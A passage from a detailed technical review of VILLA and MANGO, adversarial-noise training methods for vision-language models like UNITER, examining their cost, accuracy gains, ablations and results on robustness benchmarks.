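The largest step size is 200 times the smallest. On NLVR2 the large model's steps are 20 times as long as the base model's, while on RefCOCO they are a fifth as long. These values follow no obvious principle. Gan and colleagues probably chose whatever gave the best accuracy on each task, which would be reasonable for a regulariser. An engineer building a defence would more likely start from the attack the model has to withstand.

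The VILLA paper does not report the radius ε. It lists the step size, the number of steps and the KL weight as the only settings VILLA adds to UNITER's, although the algorithm needs ε for both the random start and the projection. Readers can therefore work out the distance the search covers, but not the total length of the perturbation.

For VQA, the model trains on perturbations that have moved at most two steps, or 0.002, from their random start. If the radius ε was above about 0.005, two steps could not move a typical starting perturbation past it, and the projection would have had no effect on training. With a radius of 0.01, for example, the random start would be about 0.0058 long, nearly three times the distance covered by the search, so the perturbation would be mostly random noise. If the radius was 0.002 instead, the search would contribute more than the random start, and the projection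 would affect training. It is unclear from the published settings which case is closer to the actual training.

### Schedule and cost

The original UNITER-base took 200,000 pretraining steps. For VILLA, Gan and colleagues ran 100,000 ordinary steps and then 100,000 adversarial ones. The large model took 500,000 steps, and to save time they made only the last 75,000 adversarial. They applied VILLA to two of the pretraining tasks, masked language modelling and image-text matching. In the appendix to an earlier version of the paper, they also describe a preliminary experiment in which all 200,000 steps of the base model were adversarial.

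Fine-tuning is much shorter, taking 6,000 updates for VQA with the base model, 5,000 with the large one, and between 3,000 and 12,000 across all tasks. VCR needed a second round of pretraining, on its own training data, because its movie scenes and questions differ from the captioned images used in the first round. This second round had already helped UNITER, and Gan and colleagues made it adversarial too, running it for 60,000 steps.

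One reviewer of the paper by Gan and colleagues worried that VILLA started from a finished UNITER model and so received more training than UNITER did. The adversarial steps replace ordinary ones, so both models get the same number of pretraining updates, which partly addresses the concern. But VILLA still uses more computation, because each adversarial update requires more. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, had matched total training time in their test of ALUM.

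"Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning" estimates that VILLA takes K times as much computation as UNITER, or three times as much with K = 3. On that estimate, pretraining the base model took about twice as much computation as usual, because 100,000 steps used the normal amount and another 100,000 used three times that. Pretraining the large model took about 1.3 times as much as usual.

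Training may have taken more computation than the estimate of K times, which seems to count rounds rather than passes. If the program followed the published algorithm exactly, each update needed a clean pass, an image pass and a text pass in each of three rounds, or nine passes. The clean pass gives the same result every time if dropout stays fixed, so computing it only once would reduce the total to seven. With seven times the normal computation per adversarial update, pretraining would take four times as much computation as usual for the base model and 1.9 times as much for the large one. However, Gan and colleagues describe the two perturbations as applied "alternatively", so their program may have perturbed only one modality per batch, which would save some of these passes.

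The cost limited their own experiments. They applied VILLA to LXMERT only during fine-tuning, because adversarial pretraining took too long.

Li and colleagues, who had all worked on VILLA, later measured its training time with the base model at 1.92 seconds per step. Their own method, MANGO, replaces the gradient search with a small neural network that learns to generate harmful noise. It took 1.44 seconds per step with the same batch size and number of processors. They did not publish a time for ordinary UNITER training under the same conditions, so these measurements don't show how much slower VILLA is than standard training.

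## How much accuracy does the training add on ordinary test data, and why?

With this extra computation, VILLA raised UNITER's accuracy by about one percentage point on most tasks and by two to three points on visual commonsense reasoning (VCR). When Gan and colleagues published the scores below in 2020, VILLA had the best results on all six of their tasks.

| Test | UNITER-base | VILLA-base | UNITER-large | VILLA-large |
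|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA (test-std) | 72.91 | 73.67 | 74.02 | 74.87 |
| VCR, answer and rationale both right | 58.2 | 60.6 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| NLVR2 | 77.85 | 79.30 | 79.98 | 81.47 |
| SNLI-VE | 78.28 | 79.03 | 79.38 | 80.02 |
| RefCOCOg | 86.52 | 88.03 | 87.73 | 88.97 |
| RefCOCO+ (test A) | 86.19 | 86.95 | 86.34 | 86.22 |
| Flickr30k, finding the image | 72.52 | 74.74 | 75.56 | 76.26 |
| Flickr30k, finding the caption | 85.90 | 86.60 | 87.30 | 87.90 |

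The Flickr30k scores are the share of searches in which the right item came first. VQA has two official test splits. On test-dev, which Gan and colleagues used for their follow-up experiments, the base model gained 0.89 points and the large model gained 0.87.

A gain of 0.89 points is about a sixth of the 5.67 points that pretraining added to UNITER-base on the same test. It is still useful in practice, because VILLA-base closes about two-thirds of the gap between UNITER-base and UNITER-large on VQA, and half of it on VCR, with half as many layers as UNITER-large.

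VILLA improved accuracy on every type of VQA question. On test-dev, the base model rose from 88.97 to 89.37 on yes/no questions, from 55.67 to 56.86 on questions about numbers, and from 62.81 to 63.90 on the rest. The gain in points was smallest on yes/no questions, but the model was already getting most of them right. In each group, VILLA removed about 3% of the errors.

Gan and colleagues suggest that VCR gained more than VQA because it is the more complex task. But part of the difference arises because the strict VCR score compounds the gains on answers and rationales. On the validation set, the large model improved by 1.23 points on answers and 2.08 points on rationales. If the two kinds of mistake were independent, the strict score would rise by about 2.6 points, close to the actual rise of 2.59.

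### Could the gains be chance?

Fine-tuning the same model twice gives slightly different scores, because the random seed changes the order of the training data and the starting weights of the output layer. Gan and colleagues report a single score for each setting and don't say how much scores vary between runs.

*Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) measured this variation by fine-tuning five models, including UNITER and LXMERT, ten times each on RefCOCO+ and NLVR2. The standard deviation averaged 0.3 points, and a model's best and worst runs often differed by a point or more. Repeating the pretraining with new seeds also moved scores by more than a point on several tasks. *Learning More May Not Be Better* (2022) ran a similar experiment, in which image retrieval on Flickr30k varied most, with 2.44 points between the best and worst of ten runs.

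The variation on the main tasks seems smaller for UNITER-base itself. Gan, Chen and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned it three times per task in *Playing Lottery Tickets with Vision and Language* and found spreads of 0.06 on VQA, 0.10 on SNLI-VE, 0.19 on NLVR2 and 0.31 on VCR. VILLA's gains on these four tasks are several times larger. But the three runs all started from the same pretrained model, so the spreads don't include random variation from pretraining.

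The smaller gains are less certain. Scores for finding captions on Flickr30k had a spread of 1.02 points, more than VILLA's gain of 0.70 points. The test has 1,000 images, so that gain amounts to seven more correct searches.

The consistency of the results is better evidence that the training improves accuracy than most of the individual gains are. Across both model sizes and all test and validation scores, VILLA beat UNITER in 64 of 68 comparisons and trailed by half a point or less in the other four. These comparisons are not independent, since one lucky pretraining run could raise many of them. But the base and large models came from separate pretraining runs, and both improved.

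Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points between versions of VILLA mean little, because Gan and colleagues report two VQA scores for adversarial fine-tuning of the large model, 74.32 in one table and 74.48 in another.

### Pretraining or fine-tuning?

Gan and colleagues used adversarial training in pretraining only, in fine-tuning only, and in both, to find out which stage matters more. For the base model they averaged eleven scores from six tasks, and for the large model only four scores, one from VQA and three from VCR. The middle column of the table averages the same four scores for the base model so that the two sizes can be compared.

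| Adversarial stage | Base, eleven scores | Base, four scores | Large, four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (average score) | 78.06 | 70.30 | 73.32 |
| Pretraining only | +0.51 | +0.37 | +0.48 |
| Fine-tuning only | +0.82 | +1.17 | +1.21 |
| Both | +1.15 | +1.62 | +1.90 |

The large model's gains given here differ from the published ones because the paper's appendix contains an error. The appendix lists UNITER-large's average as 72.32, but its four scores average 73.32. The published gains of 1.48 for pretraining and 2.21 for fine-tuning are thus one point too high and should be 0.48 and 1.21. With the published figures, adversarial pretraining would seem to help the large model about four times as much as the base model, even though only 75,000 of the large model's 500,000 steps were adversarial. With the corrected figures, the two models gain similar amounts.

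Adversarial fine-tuning adds more accuracy than adversarial pretraining on average, but which adds more depends on the task. With the base model, adversarial fine-tuning alone added 1.77 points on VCR, and adversarial pretraining alone added 0.51. On Flickr30k image retrieval, pretraining added 1.24 points and fine-tuning added 0.94, probably because image-text matching, one of the two pretraining tasks that Gan and colleagues made adversarial, is similar to retrieval.

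With ordinary fine-tuning from several points during pretraining, VILLA's base model moved ahead of UNITER's on VQA once the adversarial steps began, and the gap grew until pretraining ended. When all the pretraining steps were adversarial instead of only the second half, the VQA score rose from 73.03 to 73.18 with ordinary fine-tuning and from 73.59 to 73.69 with adversarial fine-tuning. Both differences are small enough to be chance.

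### How much comes from the KL term?

FreeLB trains on perturbed embeddings. VILLA's fine-tuning does the same but adds the KL penalty on changed predictions. Gan and colleagues compared the two methods, starting both from UNITER with ordinary pretraining.

| Fine-tuning | VQA, base | VCR, base | VQA, large | VCR, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.70 | 57.31 | 73.82 | 62.15 |
| FreeLB | 72.82 | 58.73 | 73.87 | 63.24 |
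| VILLA | 73.29 | 59.30 | 74.32 | 63.99 |

On VQA, FreeLB achieved a fifth of VILLA's gain with the base model and a tenth with the large one. On VCR, it achieved about 70% of the gain with the base model and about 60% with the large one. Training on the correct label under perturbation was evidently enough to produce most of the improvement on VCR, but little of it on VQA.

Gan and colleagues credit the KL term for the rest. They are probably right, but the comparison doesn't fully isolate the term's effect. VILLA also includes the loss on clean inputs in every round, which FreeLB's published algorithm does not, and they did not test the KL term without the adversarial label loss.

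The KL term may matter more on VQA because the model chooses from thousands of answers, compared with only four options at each step of VCR. The term covers the whole answer distribution, so it applies to many more probabilities on VQA, where several answers can be reasonable.

MANGO generates its noise with a small network and keeps both the label loss and the KL term. Li and colleagues used it only in fine-tuning and reached 73.24 on VQA with UNITER-base, almost the same as the 73.29 from VILLA's fine-tuning. It also raised NLVR2 from 77.52 to 78.36 and SNLI-VE from 78.44 to 78.87, averaged over the splits of each dataset. With LXMERT, the VQA score rose from 72.31 to 72.70. MANGO does not use VILLA's gradient search, so the gain in clean accuracy evidently does not depend on that search.

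### Signs of reduced overfitting

The most direct evidence of regularisation comes from Gan and colleagues, who adversarially fine-tuned LXMERT on VQA, NLVR2 and GQA, a large question-answering dataset of rule-based questions. Test scores rose from 72.52 to 73.18 on VQA, from 74.75 to 75.73 on NLVR2 and from 60.28 to 61.12 on GQA.

For VQA and GQA, Gan and colleagues also plotted accuracy on the training and validation data after each pass through the training set. Adversarial fine-tuning lowered LXMERT's accuracy on the training data and raised it on the validation data. This pattern is typical of regularisation, whereas a model that had simply learned faster or for longer would normally do better on both.

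Gan and colleagues do not say whether they measured training accuracy on clean or perturbed inputs. Perturbed inputs are harder, so using them would lower training accuracy even if the model had memorised just as much, and the pattern would look stronger than it is. This uncertainty does not affect the improvement on validation data.

Fine-tuning on VQA gives weaker evidence of the same kind. UNITER was ahead at first, VILLA caught up after a few hundred steps, and VILLA's lead then grew. Regularisation often slows learning at the start and helps later, when the unregularised model begins to overfit.

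Unlike the gains Tsipras and colleagues found with images, these gains don't consistently shrink as the training set grows, which suggests that the method does more than make up for a shortage of labelled data. LXMERT gained 0.84 points on GQA, which has about 1.1 million training examples, and 0.98 on NLVR2, which has 86,000. Among the smaller datasets, UNITER-base gained 1.51 points on RefCOCOg but only 0.76 on test A of RefCOCO+.

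Models may still overfit when trained on large datasets. LXMERT's pretraining data included VQA and GQA questions, and Li and colleagues suspect that this overexposure hurt its performance on other kinds of questions.

### What the attention weights show

Gan and colleagues also looked for changes inside the pretrained model by measuring its attention weights, which each transformer layer uses to mix vectors. Each of UNITER-base's 12 layers does this in 12 parallel parts called heads, for a total of 144 heads.

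The researchers used images in which annotators had marked the correct connections. Some connections linked a phrase to an image region, such as a piece of clothing, and others linked two regions by a relation such as "wearing" or "holding". When a phrase had several words, the researchers took the highest weight between the region and any of the words.

The average weight on the correct connections was 0.195 in UNITER and 0.223 in VILLA. It was higher in VILLA for all ten categories, with a small difference for vehicles (0.194 to 0.202) and a larger one for the relation "on" (0.154 to 0.201).

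In the beach photograph, a higher weight would mean that more of the surfboard's region vector enters the vector for the word "surfboard". This is consistent with better matching of words and regions, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the connection when it answers. Later layers may not use the information, or may get it through other connections. Removing the connection and checking whether the answer changes would be a better test.

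The probe also lacks a comparison with unrelated words and regions, so it can't rule out that VILLA concentrates its attention more strongly in general, including on some wrong connections. The measurements don't support a claim as strong as that of Gan and colleagues, who interpret the higher weights as a higher probability of identifying the relations.

### Was the comparison with UNITER fair?

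The reviewer who worried about extra training steps also asked Gan and colleagues why VILLA used a batch size of 5,120 for VQA when the UNITER paper gave 10,240. UNITER's released settings also use 5,120, so the batch size gave VILLA no advantage. The area chair considered the reviewers' concerns settled.

The paper doesn't compare VILLA with a UNITER model trained for the same computing time, so extra computation could account for some of VILLA's gain. FreeLB is a partial control for fine-tuning because it also needs several passes per update. It added only 0.12 points on VQA with the base model and 0.05 with the large one, so extra passes alone probably explain little of VILLA's gain on that task. They could explain more on VCR, where FreeLB did well, although FreeLB's perturbations are at least as likely to have caused that result.

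The evidence is weaker for pretraining. In the ALUM experiments on text, longer ordinary training accounted for more than a third of the apparent gain from adversarial pretraining. If the share were similar for VILLA, the base model's gain from pretraining would fall from 0.51 to about 0.3 points.

VILLA also had more settings to tune than UNITER: the step size and the KL weight. Trying several combinations and keeping the best gives a method a small advantage even if the method itself has no real effect. This probably doesn't explain the two-point gain on VCR, but it could matter for gains of a few tenths.

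### Later uses

*Playing Lottery Tickets with Vision and Language*, which shares several authors with the VILLA paper, tested the method on smaller networks. Gan and colleagues fine-tuned UNITER, removed the weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their pretrained values and trained again, repeating this until most of the weights were gone. On VQA, VCR and RefCOCO+, adversarially trained networks with 70% or 80% of their weights removed did about as well as ordinarily trained ones with 60% or 70% removed. The researchers describe adversarial training as regularisation, and the result suggests that its benefit does not depend on a full-sized network.

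*A Transformer-based Cross-modal Fusion Model with Adversarial Training for VQA Challenge 2021* (2021) describes a contest entry that also used adversarial training, perturbing only the text embeddings. The team's stated aim was to make the model more robust. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues likewise class VILLA as an adversarial defence, although its developers had aimed for clean accuracy.

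Few independent checks of the accuracy gain exist, and not all of them agree with the original results. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021) tested the released versions of VILLA and UNITER, and VILLA scored lower.

It is also unclear whether the gain carries over to models that learn from pixels end to end. In UNITER and LXMERT, adversarial training regularises only the layers after the frozen detector. The lottery-ticket researchers also pruned ViLT, which takes image patches directly, but did not report training it adversarially.

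If VILLA works mainly by restraining spare capacity, a model like ViLT may gain less from it, because pruning results suggest that ViLT has less of it. ViLT could lose only about 30% of its weights before its accuracy fell by more than 1%, whereas UNITER and LXMERT could lose up to 70%. Gan and colleagues attribute this partly to ViLT's single transformer, which has to do the visual processing that a detector does for the other two. But ViLT also has to learn its visual features during training, which gives it more opportunity to overfit to the images.

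## Does the perturbation have to be adversarial, and does it matter which modality receives it?

VILLA searches for a new perturbation for every image and question, while MANGO's noise generator does not. Li and colleagues also trained UNITER with ordinary random noise and with noise on only one modality, which helps show which parts of the method matter.

### How MANGO generates noise

Random noise is cheap, but it always comes from the same distribution, and a model can gradually adapt to it. Li and colleagues therefore trained a generator whose noise changes as the model improves. The generator takes a vector of normally distributed random numbers, passes it through a few linear layers with nonlinear functions between them, and rescales the output to a length of 1. The region features and the word embeddings each have their own generator. For the image side, the training problem is

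$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(v,w),y\big)+L\big(f_\theta(v+g_\phi(a),w),y\big)+\beta\, D\big(f_\theta(v+g_\phi(a),w),f_\theta(v,w)\big)\Big]$$

where g is the generator, φ its parameters, a the random vector and β the weight of the KL term. The three losses are the same as VILLA's, but the maximisation is different. VILLA looks for the worst perturbation of each example, while MANGO looks for one set of generator parameters that raises the average loss over the training data.

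MANGO's generator never receives the photograph or the question, so it has to learn directions that cause errors on many different examples. VILLA's search can find the particular change to the surfboard's vector that turns "blue" into "red". MANGO's noise is therefore probably less harmful to any one example than a perturbation of the same length found by a good gradient search. Li and colleagues call VILLA's perturbations "local" and MANGO's "global".

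The model's parameters are updated at every step, but the generator's are updated only once every 20 or 40 steps, using the accumulated gradients. A generator this small can get stuck in a poor solution when it is trained against a deep network. Li and colleagues therefore replaced it every 400 or 800 steps, depending on the benchmark, with a new one trained from scratch against the current model. Fine-tuning on VQA v2 took 6,000 steps with a restart every 400, so the model was trained against about 15 generators in succession.

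MANGO's measured time was 1.44 seconds per step, against VILLA's 1.92, so a 6,000-step run would take 2.4 hours instead of 3.2. This difference is smaller than the pass counts would predict, since MANGO's formula implies about three passes per step (one clean, one for each modality) and VILLA's published algorithm needs seven to nine. Either VILLA's program made fewer passes than the algorithm describes, or both methods spent much of each step on shared work such as loading data.

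### Random noise against adversarial noise

For comparison, Li and colleagues fine-tuned UNITER-base with Gaussian noise added to half the examples in each batch. They drew the noise independently for each coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

The tests used VQA-Rephrasings, IV-VQA's edited images and three other datasets. VQA-LOL Compose joins yes/no questions about one image into longer logical questions, such as "Is the man carrying a surfboard and is the beach empty?" VQA-LOL Supplement does the same with extra questions based on object labels and captions. VQA-CP v2 rearranges VQA v2 so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing.

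| Noise in training | VQA-Rephrasings | VQA-LOL Compose | VQA-LOL Supplement | IV-VQA, answers changed (lower is better) | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.56 | 54.54 | 50.00 | 8.47 | 47.29 |
| Image, Gaussian | 65.17 | 54.46 | 50.68 | 8.45 | 47.29 |
| Image, adversarial | 65.42 | 54.59 | 52.54 | 7.52 | 47.38 |
| Image, adversarial and masking | 65.51 | 56.67 | 55.20 | 7.39 | 47.51 |
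| Text, Gaussian | 64.73 | 53.66 | 54.59 | 8.46 | 46.59 |
| Text, adversarial | 65.36 | 54.12 | 52.95 | 7.99 | 47.09 |
| Text, adversarial and masking | 65.63 | 55.79 | 56.54 | 7.53 | 47.45 |
| Both, adversarial and masking | 65.80 | 56.22 | 56.49 | 7.32 | 47.52 |

Gaussian image noise produced about 70% as much gain as adversarial image noise on reworded questions. It produced almost no gain on edited images, where adversarial image noise cut the share of changed answers from 8.47% to 7.52%.

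Gaussian text noise was less reliable. It lowered accuracy by 0.88 points on Compose and 0.70 on VQA-CP v2, and barely helped on reworded questions. But on Supplement it raised accuracy by 4.59 points, more than the 2.95 from adversarial text noise. This result contradicts Li and colleagues' claim that adversarial noise is a universal improvement over Gaussian noise. Adversarial text noise without masking also did slightly worse than no noise on Compose and VQA-CP v2.

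### Was the comparison fair to random noise?

Besides choosing the noise direction differently from the adversarial version, the Gaussian version has no KL term and uses much longer noise vectors. MANGO's noise has a length of 1, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a length of about 23 for a region feature (2,048 coordinates) and about 14 for a word embedding (768 coordinates).

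This extra length partly makes up for the noise's random direction. A random vector of length 1 in 2,048 dimensions typically extends only about 0.02 along the gradient. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 typically extends about 0.5 along it, half as far as a perturbation of length 1 that points exactly along the gradient. But the noise is equally likely to point up or down the gradient, and nearly all of its length is in other directions. Noise this large may have distorted the word embeddings too much, which would explain the losses with Gaussian text noise. Li and colleagues report no results for Gaussian noise of other sizes.

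The KL term probably matters more than the length. When Li and colleagues removed it from the full version of MANGO, accuracy on VQA-Rephrasings fell from 65.80 to 65.01, erasing nearly two-thirds of MANGO's gain. Without it, MANGO's adversarial noise and masking did no better than plain Gaussian image noise, which scored 65.17, also without a KL term. On VQA-LOL, with both parts combined, removing the KL term lowered accuracy from 56.61 to 54.55, erasing about half the gain.

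The KL term may also explain the results on edited images. It penalises changes in the model's predictions, and IV-VQA measures nearly the same thing by counting changed answers. Li and colleagues did not test IV-VQA without the KL term.

The missing comparison is with random noise plus the KL term. R3F used that combination in language models, and Aghajanyan and colleagues found that it roughly matched adversarial methods. The same could be true of vision-language models, at least on reworded questions.

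Li and colleagues came close to this comparison when they reduced MANGO's generator to a single linear layer. Its noise remained Gaussian before rescaling, because a linear layer can change only the mean and covariance of Gaussian noise. Accuracy fell by only 0.26 points on VQA-Rephrasings, to 65.54, but by 3.47 points on VQA-LOL, to 53.14, so the more complex noise seems to matter for long logical questions. However, the linear generator was still trained to raise the loss, so the test doesn't show what purely random noise would do with a KL term.

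### Evidence from other models

Later language-model experiments also give no clear winner. *NEFTune* (2023) describes a method that adds uniform random noise to token embeddings during instruction tuning. Its scaling rule, borrowed from adversarial training, makes the noise about 0.58 times as long as the chosen radius. FreeLB and VILLA begin each search in essentially the same way, but they then take gradient steps, which NEFTune omits.

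In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) compared NEFTune with adversarial training for language models with only a small set of trainable weights. Their basic adversarial method takes one gradient step on the embeddings. They trained models on 1,000 examples to name the relation between two words, then tested them on words with a letter deleted. Ordinary training scored 60.67, adversarial noise 60.84 and random noise 61.19, with reported uncertainties of 0.9 to 2.2 points. On unmodified words, adversarial noise was ahead, by 89.83 to 89.08.

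The ranking of the methods also changed between two tasks in which the model writes an answer, each with 200 training examples. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, NEFTune scored 59.72, ordinary training 58.92 and FreeLB 57.00. On TweetQA, which asks questions about tweets, FreeLB scored 76.57, NEFTune 69.34 and ordinary training 68.09. The two tests used different language models, which may partly explain the change. Cohen and colleagues did find a consistent advantage for adversarial noise when they corrupted the words of banking questions, and it persisted as they corrupted more words.

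*Light-weight Fine-tuning Method for Defending Adversarial Noise in Pre-trained Medical Vision-Language Models* (2024) compares random and adversarial noise in the captions used to pretrain a medical version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. At a noise level of 5%, both kinds improved results on later tasks, and adversarial noise helped slightly more. At higher levels, random noise reduced performance faster. Comparing them at a single level can therefore mislead, because the effect depends on the amount of noise as well as its direction.

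### What masking adds

MANGO also randomly masks the image and text inputs. It replaces some image region features with zeros, as UNITER's pretraining does, and inserts mask tokens between the words of the question without removing any words.

Li and colleagues introduced masking because noise does not change the number of words in a question or the set of regions in an image. Training questions in VQA v2 average 6.2 words, while test questions in Compose and Supplement average about 12 and 15. Erasing an object from an IV-VQA photograph also changes the set of regions the model receives.

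On reworded questions, masking added only 0.09 points when combined with adversarial image noise and 0.27 with adversarial text noise. Its largest gains were on VQA-LOL, where it added between 1.67 and 3.59 points.

Li and colleagues attribute the gains on VQA-LOL to longer training questions. This can explain only part of the gains, because masking image regions does not lengthen the question. On Compose, masking images added more (2.08 points) than masking text (1.67). On Supplement, masking text added more, but masking images still added 2.66 points. Masking part of either input may stop the model from relying too much on a single clue.

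Li and colleagues report no results for masking without adversarial noise, so some of these gains may not require an adversary. They also adapted the masking to each test, inserting mask tokens for the base model at a rate of 15% for VQA-Rephrasings, 45% for VQA-LOL and 60% for VQA-CP v2, and found that training was sensitive to these rates. Someone who doesn't know in advance how the questions will change could not choose the rates this way.

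Masking also helped VILLA, but only slightly on reworded questions, where it raised accuracy from 65.35 to 65.46. MANGO's learned generator did at least as well on this test as VILLA's gradient search, scoring 65.91 when it started from the same adversarially pretrained model. VILLA was slightly ahead on ordinary VQA, by 73.59 to 73.45. Neither result suggests that a model needs a separate search for each example.

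### Image, text or both?

Perturbing either modality alone gave most of the benefit. Gan and colleagues had expected perturbing both to help more, because the model would train on more varied examples.

| Modality perturbed by VILLA | VQA, base | VCR, base | VQA, large | VCR, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72.70 | 57.31 | 73.82 | 62.15 |
| Text only | 73.50 | 59.67 | 74.55 | 64.63 |
| Image only | 73.50 | 59.68 | 74.46 | 64.51 |
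| Both, one at a time | 73.59 | 59.75 | 74.69 | 65.18 |

Perturbing either modality alone raised the base model's VQA score by 0.80 points. Perturbing both raised it by 0.89, well below the roughly 1.60 expected if the two benefits were separate. The overlap was even greater on VCR, where the gains were 2.36 points from text, 2.37 from images and 2.44 from both. Most of the improvement seems to come from something the two kinds of perturbation share.

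Part of the overlap could come from pretraining. Gan and colleagues don't say whether they also perturbed only one modality when pretraining the single-modality versions. If all versions started from the same adversarially pretrained model, about 0.33 of the 0.80 points would come from pretraining. The other 0.47 points would still be the same whether images or text were perturbed.

The large model gained a little more from having both, especially on VCR, where the difference was at least 0.55 points. This may reflect the large model's greater capacity, or it may be chance, since each score comes from a single run.

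The results for perturbing both modalities in the same pass are less clear. In their reply to reviewers, Gan and colleagues reported that the base model scored 73.15 on VQA and 59.56 on VCR with simultaneous perturbation, compared with 73.59 and 59.75 when they perturbed one modality at a time. They called simultaneous perturbation slightly worse and suggested that it might add too much noise. In a footnote to the published paper, they instead wrote that the two schemes performed similarly, and they gave no numbers.

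"Similar" is a fair description of the VCR result, but the VQA difference of 0.44 points is half of VILLA's gain and much larger than the 0.06-point spread between fine-tuning runs of UNITER-base from a single pretrained model. Simultaneous perturbation might have done better with a smaller step size or radius, but Gan and colleagues don't say whether they tried this.

### Does noise in one modality help with changes in the other?

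MANGO's results without masking mostly do not show text noise helping most with reworded questions and image noise helping most with edited images. Adversarial training should produce that pattern if it teaches a model to resist particular kinds of change.

On reworded questions, adversarial image noise raised accuracy by 0.86 points and adversarial text noise by 0.80. Gaussian image noise raised it by 0.61 points and Gaussian text noise by 0.17. Image noise helped even though the photograph is the same for every wording of a question, so tolerating changes to images does not itself improve accuracy on this test.

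On edited images, text noise reduced the share of changed answers from 8.47% to 7.99%, although the wording of the questions stayed the same. Image noise reduced it to 7.52%, about twice the improvement, so some of the effect may be specific to images. With masking, the difference nearly disappeared, at 7.39% for images and 7.53% for text.

These results fit general regularisation better than protection specific to one modality. A model that overfits less should do better on both reworded questions and edited images, whichever input was perturbed during training. The KL term could have the same effect, because it penalises changes in the model's predictions wherever the perturbation is applied.

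Another explanation is that training on image noise could make UNITER's later layers more tolerant of disturbed word vectors. Its transformer layers mix image and text vectors, so perturbing a surfboard region also disturbs the vector for the word "surfboard" in later layers. We can't tell from benchmark accuracy alone whether gains come from this tolerance, shared between the modalities, or from regularisation.

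Li and colleagues report no error bars, and their tables show that small differences are unreliable. UNITER-base scores 46.93 on VQA-CP v2 in the main results but 47.29 in the noise comparison. On GQA-OOD, a test with unusual answer distributions, MANGO-base scores 55.15 in one table and 54.47 in another. Differences of this size could reverse every ranking in the VQA-CP v2 column except perhaps the low ranking of Gaussian text noise. They are also much larger than the 0.06-point difference between image and text noise on reworded questions.

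The difference of 0.47 percentage points between image and text noise on edited images is harder to dismiss. IV-VQA has about 120,000 image-question pairs, so the difference amounts to more than 500 answers, too many to attribute to the choice of test questions. Retraining the same version might still change its score by as much, and Li and colleagues would have needed several runs of each version to rule that out.

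A more direct test would attack one modality at a time. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* does this and finds that a worst-case perturbation of any single modality can make standard multimodal models fail. Researchers could train UNITER with image noise only, then run a PGD search on the question's embeddings. If the loss rose as much as in an ordinarily trained model, image noise would have improved accuracy without making the model more tolerant of perturbed text. A smaller rise would be evidence that tolerance gained from image noise carries over to text, though only for perturbations in embedding space.

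## Do the trained models cope better with reworded questions, edited images and questions written to fool them?

Reviewers of the VILLA paper asked whether training on perturbed embeddings made the model more robust to adversarial attacks and paraphrases. Gan and colleagues had not run any attacks, and replied that this area was largely unexplored for vision-language models. An image attack needs reliable gradients through the detector, and a question attack needs new wording that still fits the image. Gan and colleagues tested paraphrases and left attacks to future work.

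### Reworded questions

Gan and colleagues tested the models on VQA-Rephrasings, which contains reworded questions from the VQA v2 validation set. Researchers often train models on that set too, so Gan and colleagues retrained UNITER-base and VILLA-base on the training set alone. VILLA answered 71.27% of the original questions correctly, compared with 70.35% for UNITER. On the reworded questions, VILLA's accuracy was 65.35% and UNITER's was 64.56%.

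UNITER therefore lost 5.79 points on reworded questions, and VILLA lost 5.92. If adversarial training had specifically made the model more tolerant of new wording, VILLA should have lost fewer points than UNITER. BAN, an older model built only for VQA, lost 9.10 points, so UNITER's pretraining or architecture evidently reduced the loss from rewording, but VILLA's adversarial training did not reduce it further.

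Average accuracy can hide inconsistency, so Shah and colleagues also defined a consensus score. The strictest version gives a model credit only if it answers the original question and all three rewordings correctly. Li and colleagues found that this score rose from 56.31% for UNITER-base to 57.93% for VILLA-base, a gain of 1.62 points. Under the same lenient standard for what counts as a correct answer, the share of individual questions answered correctly rose by only 0.89 points.

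However, a model that answers single questions more accurately will also get more complete sets right. UNITER-large beat UNITER-base by 3.15 points on single questions and 4.55 on complete sets. At that ratio, VILLA's 0.89-point gain on single questions would bring a gain of about 1.3 points on complete sets. The remaining 0.3 points or so of its gain on complete sets may be extra consistency, but that is only about 130 of the 40,504 sets.

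### Nine benchmarks

Li and colleagues also compared UNITER, VILLA and MANGO on eight other benchmarks. They use "robustness" to mean generalisation to challenging test sets, not resistance to attacks.

VQA-Introspect pairs a question that needs reasoning with simpler questions about what is visible, and a model has to answer both kinds correctly. CV-VQA edits the images for counting questions, erasing one of the objects to be counted so that the correct answer falls by one.

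| Benchmark | UNITER-base | VILLA-base | MANGO-base | UNITER-large | VILLA-large | MANGO-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wording* | | | | | | |
| VQA-Rephrasings | 64.56 | 65.35 | 65.80 | 67.64 | 68.16 | 68.33 |
| *Reasoning* | | | | | | |
| VQA-LOL Compose | 54.54 | 54.90 | 56.22 | 58.60 | 58.66 | 59.45 |
| VQA-LOL Supplement | 50.00 | 56.17 | 56.49 | 55.95 | 58.29 | 60.50 |
| VQA-Introspect | 56.80 | 58.29 | 58.33 | 57.64 | 62.00 | 62.14 |
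| GQA | 59.99 | 60.26 | 60.65 | 60.30 | 61.38 | 61.10 |
| *Edited images (lower is better)* | | | | | | |
| IV-VQA | 8.47 | 7.07 | 7.32 | 8.20 | 6.70 | 6.69 |
| CV-VQA | 40.67 | 38.28 | 38.11 | 36.66 | 37.55 | 35.52 |
| *Shifted answers* | | | | | | |
| VQA-CP v2 | 46.93 | 46.39 | 47.52 | 50.98 | 49.10 | 52.76 |
| GQA-OOD | 53.43 | 54.11 | 55.15 | 53.65 | 55.26 | 56.40 |
| *Ordinary questions* | | | | | | |
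| VQA v2 | 72.70 | 73.59 | 73.24 | 73.82 | 74.69 | 74.26 |

The overall averages for the base models are 40.98 for UNITER, 42.37 for VILLA and 42.80 for MANGO, with the two image scores counted as negative. These averages include the ordinary VQA v2 score. Without it, VILLA's gain over UNITER is 1.45 points instead of 1.39.

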